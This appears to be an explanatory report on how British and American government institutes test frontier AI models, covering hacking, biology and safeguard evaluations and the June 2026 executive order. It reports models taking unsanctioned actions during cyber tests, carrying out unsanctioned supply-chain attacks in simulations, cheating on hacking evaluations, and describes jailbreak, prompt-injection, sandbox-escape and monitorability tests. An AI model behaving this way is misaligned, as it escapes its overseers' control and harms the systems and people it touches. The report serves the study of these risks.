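# Government Testing of Frontier AI Models and the Political and International Agreement Behind It

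## What is government testing of frontier AI models, and how did it begin?

In government testing of frontier AI models, public bodies examine the most capable AI systems before or soon after companies release them. A frontier model is a general-purpose model that can write, program and answer questions on almost any subject, and that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini models are the best-known examples. Britain and the United States founded the first government institutes for this work in November 2023. They are now called the UK AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and both depend mainly on companies handing over their models voluntarily.

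The basic unit of this work is the evaluation, a structured test of a model. Some evaluations measure what a model can do, such as whether it can find a flaw in software and write code to exploit it. Others examine how a model tends to behave, such as whether it deceives the people instructing it. Evaluations can also test how well a model's safeguards work. These are the training, filters and account checks meant to stop it from helping with dangerous requests.

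Ability and safeguards need separate tests. A model that declines to explain how to grow a dangerous virus may still know the method, and sooner or later someone may find a phrasing that gets past the refusal. Developers therefore often give the American testers a version with its safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. (NIST is the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the measurement agency in the Commerce Department that houses CAISI.)

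In pre-deployment testing, people outside the company's team examine a model before the public can use it, while the company can still easily fix a weak safeguard. Some harms appear only once a model is in use. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK institute's founding paper, set out government plans to study effects such as manipulation and bias partly after release, from usage data and incident reports.

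### Who tests, and who decides

The phrase "safety testing" covers four quite different arrangements, and much of the argument about government testing comes from mixing them up.

Every frontier company tests its own models. Its staff have the fullest access to them, and its managers decide whether to release them. In 2023 the companies did nearly all the testing themselves, and the UK government complained that no outsider could verify the results.

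A private auditor is not part of the company but normally works under a contract with it, which sets what the auditor may see and publish. Making audits compulsory would not by itself give the auditor a veto. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes a draft bill in Congress that would require frontier companies to have a licensed auditor but let them ignore the auditor's recommendations.

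The British and American institutes are government bodies that get access to models by agreement. They can bring in state expertise that a private auditor lacks, but they cannot stop a release. The British institute's founding paper stated that it was "not a regulator", would not declare any system safe and would hold no responsibility for release decisions. The trade association techUK (2024) reported that the institute described its tests as a "supplementary layer of oversight". The American institute, CAISI, has no power to issue regulations either, as the law firm Steptoe noted in *National Security and the AI Action Plan*, though its findings could prompt another agency to do so.

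A regulator with licensing power can block a product's release, as medicines regulators do with new drugs. Neither Britain nor the United States had given any agency that power over AI models by early 2026. Donald Trump expressly disclaimed it in Executive Order 14409, the order on frontier models he signed in June 2026.

### The case for a government role, and the case against

Supporters of government testing usually argue first that much of the knowledge testers need is classified. To judge whether a model could help someone build a weapon or break into a power grid, testers have to know where the hard steps lie. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, relied on this argument when he announced the British institute in October 2023. He also argued that the companies had a conflict of interest because they were competing to build the best models fastest. In *Prime Minister's speech on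 AI*, Sunak (2023) objected to their "marking their own homework". Supporters also want officials to learn what a model can do before criminals and hostile states have anything similar, so that defenders gain time to prepare.

Only the argument from secrecy strictly requires a government to do the testing. An independent private auditor could reduce the conflict of interest, and anyone who finds a danger early can warn the people exposed to it. This may be partly why both institutes emphasized national security more after the politics around them changed.

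Critics object to the delay testing can cause, especially in an industry that releases new models every few months. The objection has had some effect. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, Trump declined to sign a version of his 2026 order that gave the government 90 days of early access, then signed one that gave it 30 days less than two weeks later. The firm also warns that officials could use the review period as political leverage to extract concessions from a model's developer, even under a programme that is voluntary on paper.

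The remaining objection is that governments lack the expertise, and the evidence for this is mixed. Transformer put 2026 funding for CAISI, the American institute, at about $15 million. The British institute had almost six times as much funding and more than three times the staff. But Transformer also described CAISI's people as some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, so CAISI seems to lack money and staff more than skill.

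### Two institutes in one week

When Sunak spoke in October 2023, Britain already had a small team, the Frontier AI Taskforce, backed by £100 million. Sunak did not want to legislate yet, and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not fully understand. In the meantime, the government would test the models. On 2 November, as the first global AI Safety Summit closed at Bletchley Park, ministers made the taskforce permanent as the AI Safety Institute and kept Ian Hogarth as its chair. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* included endorsements from the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, whose models the institute most needed access to. Eleven countries and the leading developers also agreed at the summit to collaborate on safety evaluations, according to the UK AI Safety Institute's *Fourth progress report*.

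The new institute planned to test whether people could misuse models, for example in cybercrime or in chemistry and biology. It would also study models' effects on society, including bias, persuasion and damage to democracy, and test their safeguards by attacking them. It would look for signs that people could lose control of a model, such as an ability to deceive its operators or copy itself. By early February 2024, it had about two dozen researchers and had begun pre-deployment testing.

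In the same week, while Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo attended the summit, her department announced a U.S. AI Safety Institute within NIST to develop standards and evaluate the most advanced models. According to the department's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), the institute would support the work that President Joe Biden had just assigned to the department in Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October.

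Biden's order put a legal duty on companies, something Sunak had avoided. Its text, the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), rests this duty on the Defense Production Act, a law of 1950 that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. The duty fell on companies developing, or intending to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". This meant a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) that could seriously threaten security, for instance by helping non-experts make biological weapons, by automating cyberattacks or by evading human control. A model counted even if its maker had added safeguards. Companies had to report:

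- their current and planned training of such models, and how they protected the training from sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model's weights, the learned numbers that anyone needs in order to run it, and how the company secured them;
- the results of red-teaming, a structured search for flaws in which testers usually play the attacker.

NIST was to write guidance on red-teaming. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any tests they had already run that related to biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, using tools to influence real or virtual events, or self-replication.

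Biden also set a provisional threshold based on computing power. The duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if they learned mainly from biological sequence data such as DNA. Owners of computing clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations per second also had to report them. A cluster of that size running at full capacity would take between eleven and twelve days to reach the 10²⁶ threshold.

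Although this was demanding, it did not give the government access to models for testing or the power to stop their release. Officials would receive the results of a company's own tests, but until NIST published its guidance, a company that had run no such tests had no results to report.

On 29 August 2024 the institute announced that OpenAI and Anthropic had each agreed, in a memorandum of understanding, to give it access to major new models before and after their public release. The institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the two companies, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) notes that the memoranda were not legally binding.

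Two weeks later, the Commerce Department proposed turning the reporting duty into a standing rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) would have required developers to report every quarter.

### What survived the change of president

Trump rescinded Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed his own order, telling officials to review everything done under Biden's and to suspend or revise whatever conflicted with the new policy. A White House fact sheet, quoted in Route Fifty's *Trump signs AI executive order* (2025), called Biden's order "dangerous" and its requirements for companies unnecessarily burdensome.

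The repeal removed the order on which the compulsory reports were based. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025) still included the title of the proposed quarterly rule in a list of the bureau's planned rules, but a proposed rule is not binding until the agency makes it final.

The compulsory part of Biden's policy ended with his order, but the voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, which had looked weaker, remained. Although NIST had presented them in 2024 as building on the order, they depended on the companies' consent, which the companies did not withdraw. In *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation*, NIST described the collaboration as a task that Trump had assigned. The administration later renegotiated the terms, and a spokesperson told Axios, in *U.S. ramps up frontier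 AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), that both partnerships were "ongoing".

Both institutes changed their names in 2025, Britain's first. On 14 February, Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government that had replaced Sunak's, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It gained a team on criminal misuse, to work with the Home Office on problems such as AI-made images of child sexual abuse, and it would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech. In the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", and Hogarth said its focus had been on security from the start. That is hard to reconcile with the founding paper, which had made bias and other social harms one of four priorities. Kyle's claim is more accurate for the rest of the institute's work. In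 a letter to Parliament ten days later, Kyle (2025) told the institute to take a leading role in testing models "open or closed", wherever they came from, and still recognised that danger might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them.

In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, turned the U.S. AI Safety Institute into CAISI. In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he attacked "censorship and regulations" imposed in the name of national security, but the duties he listed were less of a break from the institute's earlier work. CAISI would stay inside NIST, make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Lutnick also added more competitive tasks: comparing American models with those of adversaries,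 looking for backdoors in foreign systems, and resisting what the department considered burdensome regulation of American technology abroad.

Observers disagreed about how much had changed. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, relayed a statement welcoming the continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities not semantics*, saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and global competitiveness. The list of duties partly supports both views. Weapons and hacking, which Biden had also put near the top, stayed, but Lutnick's examples omitted evasion of human control, the third danger in Biden's definition.

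It came back in part a month later, as a research subject, in the White House's AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025 (AGORA, *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025). The plan recommended a programme, led by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA with CAISI collaborating, to study how models work inside and how to keep them under control. It also gave CAISI the lead in evaluating frontier systems for national security risks, in partnership with their developers and with agencies that have expertise in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. The reasoning was that American models, as the most advanced, were "likely to be a preview" of what foreign adversaries would soon possess, which applied the early-warning argument to competition with China.

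The plan also assigned CAISI to examine Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points, and to assess whether adversaries' systems were creating weaknesses in American infrastructure. CAISI was to help prepare for AI failures and attacks, and to bring federal agencies and researchers together at least twice a year to compare evaluation methods. The White House also wanted CAISI and other agencies to recruit leading AI researchers. NIST was to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its general guidance on AI risk, so the American government, like the British, set aside social harms while keeping the security tests.

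All of these were recommendations to federal agencies, and none obliged a company to submit a model. In January 2026 the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026) described CAISI as testing the most advanced American and foreign models. Congress had still not written CAISI's duties into law, so a later commerce secretary could reorganise it as easily as Lutnick had.

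## What do government testers do to a model?

A test normally starts with an agreement between the institute and the developer. On 5 May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover testing before release, further assessment afterwards and joint research. NIST said the agreements also allow tests in classified settings, and that specialists from other agencies can take part. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) announced new agreements with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and with Microsoft on the day CAISI signed its agreements.

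The two institutes have sometimes tested models together, as in late 2024, when they examined an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. Those models were so much weaker than today's that the results are now mostly of historical interest.

If a developer publishes its model's weights, testers need no agreement, because anyone can download an "open-weight" model and run it.

### What the testers receive

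Even under an agreement, the model usually stays with its developer. For a comparison in July 2026, CAISI's staff used a cloud interface to send prompts to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models and receive answers, much as a customer's software would. For the Chinese models in the same comparison, they downloaded the weights and ran them on their own servers, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). American testers can therefore study a Chinese open-weight model more closely than most American ones, because having the weights lets them inspect the calculations inside a model or retrain it as they like, which an ordinary interface does not allow.

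Developers can reduce a model's safeguards for testers to different degrees. CAISI measured ability using American models with the outer filters switched off but the refusal training still in place, so its scores may somewhat understate what the models can do. To measure safeguards, it used the versions sold to the public. Some testers get an even more permissive model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with that model, describes giving SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, a "helpful-only" version without the usual refusals on biology.

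Testers are often short of time. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, AISI studied whether people could follow the model's reasoning well enough to monitor it, but could not complete the tests of Astra on long tasks with tools. It also warned that limited testing time had reduced the depth of its analysis. Some of the evidence was missing too, because the interface left out up to 80% of the summaries of Astra's reasoning on long simulated cyberattacks.

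### Hacking tasks and simulated networks

Testers then choose which dangers to look for. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers two years of research on more than 30 frontier systems, in areas including hacking, chemistry and biology. Much of what the two institutes published in 2026 is about hacking. One likely reason is that a computer can check almost immediately whether an attack worked, while nobody can safely test whether a recipe for a pathogen works.

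The simplest hacking tests are capture-the-flag tasks. Testers hide a short piece of text, the flag, in a computer system with a weakness, and the model has to find and exploit the weakness to read the flag. AISI grades these tasks by the experience a person would need. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, 18 of the 70 tasks it uses for comparisons over time are for people with a technical background but little knowledge of security, 25 are for apprentices, 19 are for practitioners and 8 are for experts with ten or more years in the field. AISI has timed human experts on more than a third of its tasks and relies on experts' estimates for the rest.

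ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University, is closer to real attacks. It uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that repaired it, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. Each flaw has 16 possible achievements, from triggering a crash to running any code the attacker chooses. In CAISI's July 2026 comparison, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview earned 57.2% of the available credit, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 earned 40.7%, and GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, earned 21.4%.

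Tasks like these test one skill at a time, but a real intruder has to carry out dozens of steps in sequence. AISI therefore built simulated networks, which it calls cyber ranges. The best known, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network with about 20 machines in four sections. A model starts with a foothold in the network and must complete 32 steps, from looking around to taking full control. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

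No model had completed the whole attack before Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model completed it in 3 of 10 attempts and got through 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview also solved 73% of expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could solve before April 2025.

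AISI's ranges had no human defenders or defensive software, and models were not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had been given access, but AISI could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. Mythos Preview also failed to finish a second range, "Cooling Tower", which centres on industrial control systems. It got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the test provided little evidence about its skill with industrial equipment.

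Testers also have to keep the attacks inside the simulation, and they have not always succeeded. In August 2026, AISI disclosed that Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had taken 19 unsanctioned actions during cyber tests, as reported in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). AISI has since tightened the security of its test environment.

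### Biology, chemistry and autonomy

Testers can't have someone build a weapon to see how much a model helps, so they ask the model about the steps where beginners tend to fail, above all fixing experiments that have gone wrong. They then ask human experts the same questions. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra gives the fullest recent example, though OpenAI ran that test itself.

OpenAI tested Astra on 322 virology questions from SecureBio. Each describes a laboratory problem and lists four to ten statements, and an answer earns credit only if it selects every true statement and no false ones. The 36 virologists in the comparison group averaged 22.1%. OpenAI set its warning level at 31%, roughly what an expert at the 80th percentile scored, and Astra reached 55.8%. On 108 questions about errors in published laboratory protocols, Astra scored 41.4%, below the 80th-percentile score of 54%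 among 19 scientists with PhDs.

Refusals make such scores hard to interpret. On a third set, 60 questions about practical know-how, Astra scored 63.3%, well below the experts' 80%. But it had declined many questions, and when OpenAI counted every refusal as correct, the score rose to 90%. The true figure lies between the two, so whether Astra crossed the threshold depends on how one counts the refusals. OpenAI chose the cautious interpretation. It also uses biology results as a guide for chemistry, because it considers biological weapons the more severe danger.

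AISI has also tried a more practical biology test. In October 2026 it published a study of whether AI coding agents could rebuild specialised biological AI tools from limited information. If they can, restricting access to the original tools will be less effective.

Autonomy tests measure whether a model could act on its own in ways that people would struggle to stop. AISI's RepliBench (2025) tests for the abilities a model would need to copy itself, and its SandboxEscapeBench (2026) tests whether a model can break out of a closed environment. Other tests examine what a model tends to do. In simulations that AISI reported on 28 September 2026, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people install, more often than earlier OpenAI models. Less than four weeks earlier, OpenAI had reported that Astra was better than its predecessor at staying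 within security boundaries. Both findings can be true because they come from different scenarios, but any judgement of a model's behaviour clearly depends heavily on the situations testers put it in.

In another autonomy test for the Astra system card, AISI measured what Astra could do without writing out its reasoning, because people who monitor a model often rely on that reasoning. Astra could solve competition maths problems about half the time when they would take a person 31 minutes. The equivalent figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was under four minutes. AISI cautioned that Astra's figure might be too high if some of the problems were in its training data.

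### How hard the testers try

A low score can mean that a model lacks an ability or that the testers did not bring it out. Testers try to rule out the second explanation by giving the model better tools, better instructions and more attempts, which is called elicitation. Small choices can affect the score. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics, it used an answer format that Z.ai recommends, and scores were 5–10% lower without it.

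The biggest choice is usually how much computing a model may use on each task. Testers set this limit in tokens, the words and fragments of words that a model reads and writes. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, about 8% of the institute's narrow hacking tasks were solved only when models had at least 10 million tokens, and no model finished "The Last Ones" with fewer than 30 million. AISI also estimates the length of task, measured in human working time, that the best models can complete 80% of the time. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased that estimate from roughly 2 hours to 14. If a model's score is still rising when it runs out of tokens, the score is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

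AISI found that more computing helped most where a model can check its own work, for instance by running an attack and seeing whether it succeeds. On a set of healthcare questions, every model stopped improving within its usual computing limit.

Thorough testing is expensive, though perhaps less than people expect. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* describes a full evaluation as five runs on each of 107 tasks, with up to 50 million tokens per run, or almost 27 billion tokens at most. AISI put the price of a 100-million-token run on its simulated network at about $85 for Claude Opus 4.6. At that rate, the full evaluation would cost around $23,000. Newer models may cost more, but time and access seem to limit the testing of a single model more than money does.

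### Why the number of attempts matters

If a model solves a task on 10% of attempts, the chance that it fails ten independent attempts in a row is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The chance that it succeeds at least once in ten is therefore about 65%.

If a model completes a task in about 10% of attempts, testers will probably record a failure if they try once and at least one success if they try ten times. A rule such as "a model is dangerous if it can complete this attack" therefore has no fixed meaning unless it specifies the number of attempts. Ten attempts would still miss this ability about a third of the time, and testers would need 22 to bring that risk below 10%.

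Whether testers should measure success on one attempt or over several depends on the attacker's situation. Someone attacking a poorly monitored network can try again after a failure and will know when an attempt has worked, so an ability that appears once in ten attempts is already a danger. Success on a single attempt is a better guide when the network is well monitored, because the first failure might alert the defenders. It is also a better guide in biology, where a person with ten different answers to a laboratory problem may have no quick way to tell which one is right.

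Averages across many tasks can also mislead. A model that scores 10% overall may have a one-in-ten chance of solving each task, so ten attempts at each would let it solve about 65% of them. Or it may always solve the same tenth of the tasks and never the rest, so extra attempts would add nothing. To tell these cases apart, testers have to report how reliably the model solves each task. AISI's 80% standard for task length sets a strict reliability threshold, so a task solved once in ten attempts would not count.

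With only ten attempts, the results are uncertain. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added two results for "The Last Ones", one from GPT-5.5 and one from a newer version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic supplied after the first test. In July 2026 AISI and CAISI together tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on the same network and published the result in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The last column below shows the range of underlying success rates that would fit each result (an exact 95% confidence interval).

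| Model | Full attacks completed in 10 attempts | Success rates that fit the result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K3 | 1 | 0.3% to 45% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, first version | 3 | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 | 26% to 88% |

The ranges overlap so much that the rise from three completions to six does not by itself prove that the newer Mythos Preview was better. Its completion of "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10 attempts is stronger evidence, because no model had completed it before. If Kimi K3's true success rate is 10%, another ten attempts could easily have produced no completions.

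A score may not show how many attempts a model needed. When OpenAI ran ExploitBench, it credited a model with everything it achieved in any of five attempts at each flaw, and GPT-6 Astra scored 100%. OpenAI thought the score might also be inflated because, in one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and then used a different known flaw from memory. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all its hacking evaluations. Testers therefore need to read the record of what a model did rather than rely on a program that only checks for the flag.

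### Testing safeguards

Safeguard tests measure how easily someone could get dangerous help from the released version of a model. CAISI keeps a private set of 30 openly malicious hacking requests. Its testers send each request plainly, then disguised with whichever of 30 published tricks works best on that model. They also grade how much relevant detail the model gives, because it can seem to comply and still provide nothing useful. For a similar set of biology requests, CAISI grades whether the model answers and in how much detail, but not whether the answer is correct.

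GLM-5.2 refused most of the malicious hacking requests, even when they were disguised. But it refused none of the ten ExploitBench tasks CAISI gave it, which involve building real attacks although they do not sound malicious. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. These results probably understate how easily someone could misuse GLM-5.2, since anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its refusal training.

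CAISI also tests whether outsiders can hijack a model while it works for a user, by planting instructions in the emails, calendar entries or documents it reads. None of 31 published attacks worked on GLM-5.2. When CAISI used an automated system to search for new attacks tailored to each model, GLM-5.2 took longer to hijack than the other open-weight models but not as long as the American ones.

Repeated attempts give an attacker a better chance of getting past a safeguard. If a safeguard holds 99% of the time, the chance that it fails at least once in 100 independent attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. OpenAI accounts for this in one of its own tests by passing a model only if it withstands every attack in the series.

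### What the tests of Chinese models found

CAISI's published evaluations have focused on Chinese models. In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. Two months later, CAISI judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at its release.

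Both institutes tested GLM-5.2, largely with different tasks, so the 2026 results allow a check on the method. CAISI found its hacking ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which had come out four months earlier. AISI reached the same conclusion from its capture-the-flag tasks, which makes the estimate more credible. The gap was wider on AISI's simulated networks, where GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI gave this result less weight because it has only a few networks. It also made no special effort to draw out the open-weight models' full ability, so it may have slightly overstated the gap.

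Chinese models' apparent lag depends heavily on the test. In CAISI's comparison, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90.4% on a public set of graduate-level science questions, almost level with Mythos Preview's 92.9%. On PortBench, CAISI's private test of rewriting programs in another programming language, DeepSeek scored 43.8% and Mythos Preview scored 80.1%. The science questions have become too easy to separate the best models. Developers may also have trained on public test material, deliberately or not, which is a good reason for governments to keep some tests secret. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a test CAISI wrote itself.

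The earlier finding on cost no longer holds. AISI estimated that, at advertised prices, a full run on "The Last Ones" cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro and about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5. DeepSeek's model was weaker on that network, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one Claude run.

The institutes published their joint test of Kimi K3 on 23 July 2026, a week after the model's release and a few days before Moonshot planned to publish the weights. They ran only a selection of their hacking tests because of the way Moonshot hosted the model. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of "The Last Ones", while the most capable American models reached step 28.5. It failed to run its own code on any of the 41 ExploitBench flaws, while the best models did so on 20. The institutes scored it at 32% on ExploitBench overall, against 24% for GLM-5.2. CAISI had scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4%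 two weeks earlier, so differences of a few points between such reports mean little.

### Who sees the results

Testers normally tell the developer about weaknesses privately, and the developer decides whether to fix them. The public may learn about a test in several ways. AISI published its own account of Mythos Preview, with charts and a list of limitations, while OpenAI's system card included AISI's findings on how easily people could monitor GPT-6 Astra.

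Many results are never published. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models, but has published detailed reports on only a few. CAISI published its reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in July, after a letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026) objected to a reported order that it stop publishing its findings.

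## What does the US executive order of June 2026 ask for, and why was it signed?

Executive Order 14409, which Donald Trump signed on 2 June 2026, asks AI companies to let the government examine models with advanced hacking ability for up to 30 days before they share those models with outside partners. Companies can decline. Few people would have expected even a voluntary request from Trump, who had scrapped Biden's reporting requirement on his first day back in office and, in December 2025, told officials to recommend a federal law overriding state AI laws that conflicted with his policy. The White House acted mainly because of one model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

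### Mythos reaches the Treasury

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April but did not offer it to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, the model had already found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws that a program's makers do not know about and so have not fixed. To give defenders a head start, Anthropic provided access to a group of launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

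This left a private company deciding who could use the best hacking tool available. Federal agencies rushed to get access, according to *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting with the heads of leading financial firms. OpenAI soon showed a similar model, GPT-5.5 Cyber, to its own list of companies and agencies.

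Relations between Anthropic and the government were already bad. *Assessing Trump’s Executive Order on AI Oversight*, by Ferren and Nguyen, reports that the Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply-chain risk" in February because Anthropic would not waive its restrictions on mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Bessent took his worries about the banks to Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, who helped reopen contact with Anthropic, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). His early involvement probably explains why the Treasury, which has no history of testing AI models, has such a large role in the order.

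### Mixed signals in May

By early May, the White House was considering a formal government role in vetting all new models. Some officials wanted the government to have first access but no power to block a release, according to New York Times reporting cited in Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026).

With the agreements it announced on 5 May, CAISI had access to the models of five leading American developers. In the announcement, NIST described CAISI as the industry's main point of contact in government for testing commercial AI, a role that other officials also wanted.

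The next day Kevin Hassett, the president's top economic adviser, said that developers should release future models only after those models had been "proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026). The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medicines in the US, so Hassett was describing licensing. Wiles posted the same day that the administration was not "in the business of picking winners and losers" (Bloomberg, *Top Trump Aide Says Administration Won’t Pick Winners in AI Race*, 2026).

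On Friday 8 May, CAISI took down its announcement. Uren (2026), in *The AI Regulation Knife Fight*, cites the Washington Post, which attributed the removal to "sensitivity" from the White House. The newspaper's sources described a "knife fight" between the Commerce Department and national security aides. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had proposed a rival testing centre under the Director of National Intelligence. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reports that the page showed an error message the following Monday and that the link later led to CAISI's general site. The agreements seem to have survived, since CSIS still counted all five companies as partners in June.

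### The signing that Trump called off

On the evening of Tuesday 19 May the White House sent a draft order to companies, and the next day it invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a signing on Thursday. It cancelled the ceremony about three hours before the start, when some executives were already in the air. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had phoned Trump that morning without telling other officials. Sacks reportedly passed on a fear in the industry that a "voluntary" review could become de facto licensing, slow American companies down and let China take the lead. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) gives the fullest account of these events.

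Trump's own explanation was similar. He said he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order, and that the United States was leading China and he did not want to get in the way of that. He also talked about jobs and said the order "could have been a blocker", according to The Daily Signal's *Why Trump Delayed an Executive Order to Protect America From Cyber Threats*. Other reported opponents included Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, while OpenAI reportedly supported the order, according to Politico reporting cited by SiliconANGLE (2026).

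The draft that Politico published closely resembles the order that Trump signed privately twelve days later. Both make participation voluntary, use a classified test of hacking ability and let the National Security Agency (NSA) decide which models count. The main change is the maximum period of government access, which fell from 90 days to 30. Some news reports said the draft required at least 90 days, but the text that PPC Land (2026) quotes makes 90 days the maximum.

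The draft also contained, word for word, the signed order's clause disclaiming any mandatory licensing. If Trump objected to delay, the shorter period largely addresses his objection. But if he shared Sacks's fear of licensing by stealth, the final text added no protection against it. The change looks more like a compromise between camps in his administration than an answer to the argument about licensing. Sacks was the draft's best-known opponent. Bessent and Wiles wanted a voluntary system, while Pete Hegseth's Pentagon pushed for tighter restrictions on models like Mythos because it feared the models would reach China, according to TechCentral.ie.

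### What section 3 asks for

Most of the order concerns the government's own computers. It tells agencies to strengthen their defences, hire specialists and prosecute people who use AI to break into systems. The testing programme is in section 3, which takes up less than a page in the Federal Register (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026).

Section 3 first requires the agencies to build a "classified benchmarking process" that measures the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models, and to set a threshold on it. A model that passes the threshold is a "covered frontier model". The order leaves the contents of the benchmark and the level of the threshold to the director of the NSA, the Pentagon agency that spies on foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. The agencies may share their assessments with developers "as appropriate",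 so a company has no guarantee of learning why its model qualified.

Next, the agencies must design a voluntary framework with the developers. A company that takes part would go through these stages:

1. It asks the government whether a model still in development is a covered frontier model.
2. If so, it gives the government access for up to 30 days, under rules to protect its secrets and guard against leaks by insiders.
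3. It works with the government to choose "trusted partners" who will get the model early, so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure such as banks and power grids.
4. It releases the model more widely when it chooses.

The order's 30-day period for government access comes before the company plans to release the model "to other trusted partners". Several summaries of the order incorrectly describe the period as running up to the public release. After the government's access, the partners have the model for a further period, which the order does not limit, so a company that follows every stage could wait much longer than 30 days to reach the public. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) make the same point to their law firm's clients in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, and advise developers to allow for the delay in their release plans.

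The order also does not say whether a foreign institute, such as Britain's, can be a trusted partner. Some critics of the draft worried that its review period would stop companies from sharing models with allied governments that run their own tests.

The agencies had 60 days to do all this. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the deadline as 1 August. The order divides the work as follows.

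| Body | Its part in the order |
| --- | --- |
| National Security Agency, for the Pentagon | Shares the lead on the benchmark and framework; its director decides on the threshold |
| Treasury | Shares the lead; also forms a clearinghouse to coordinate the finding and repair of software flaws |
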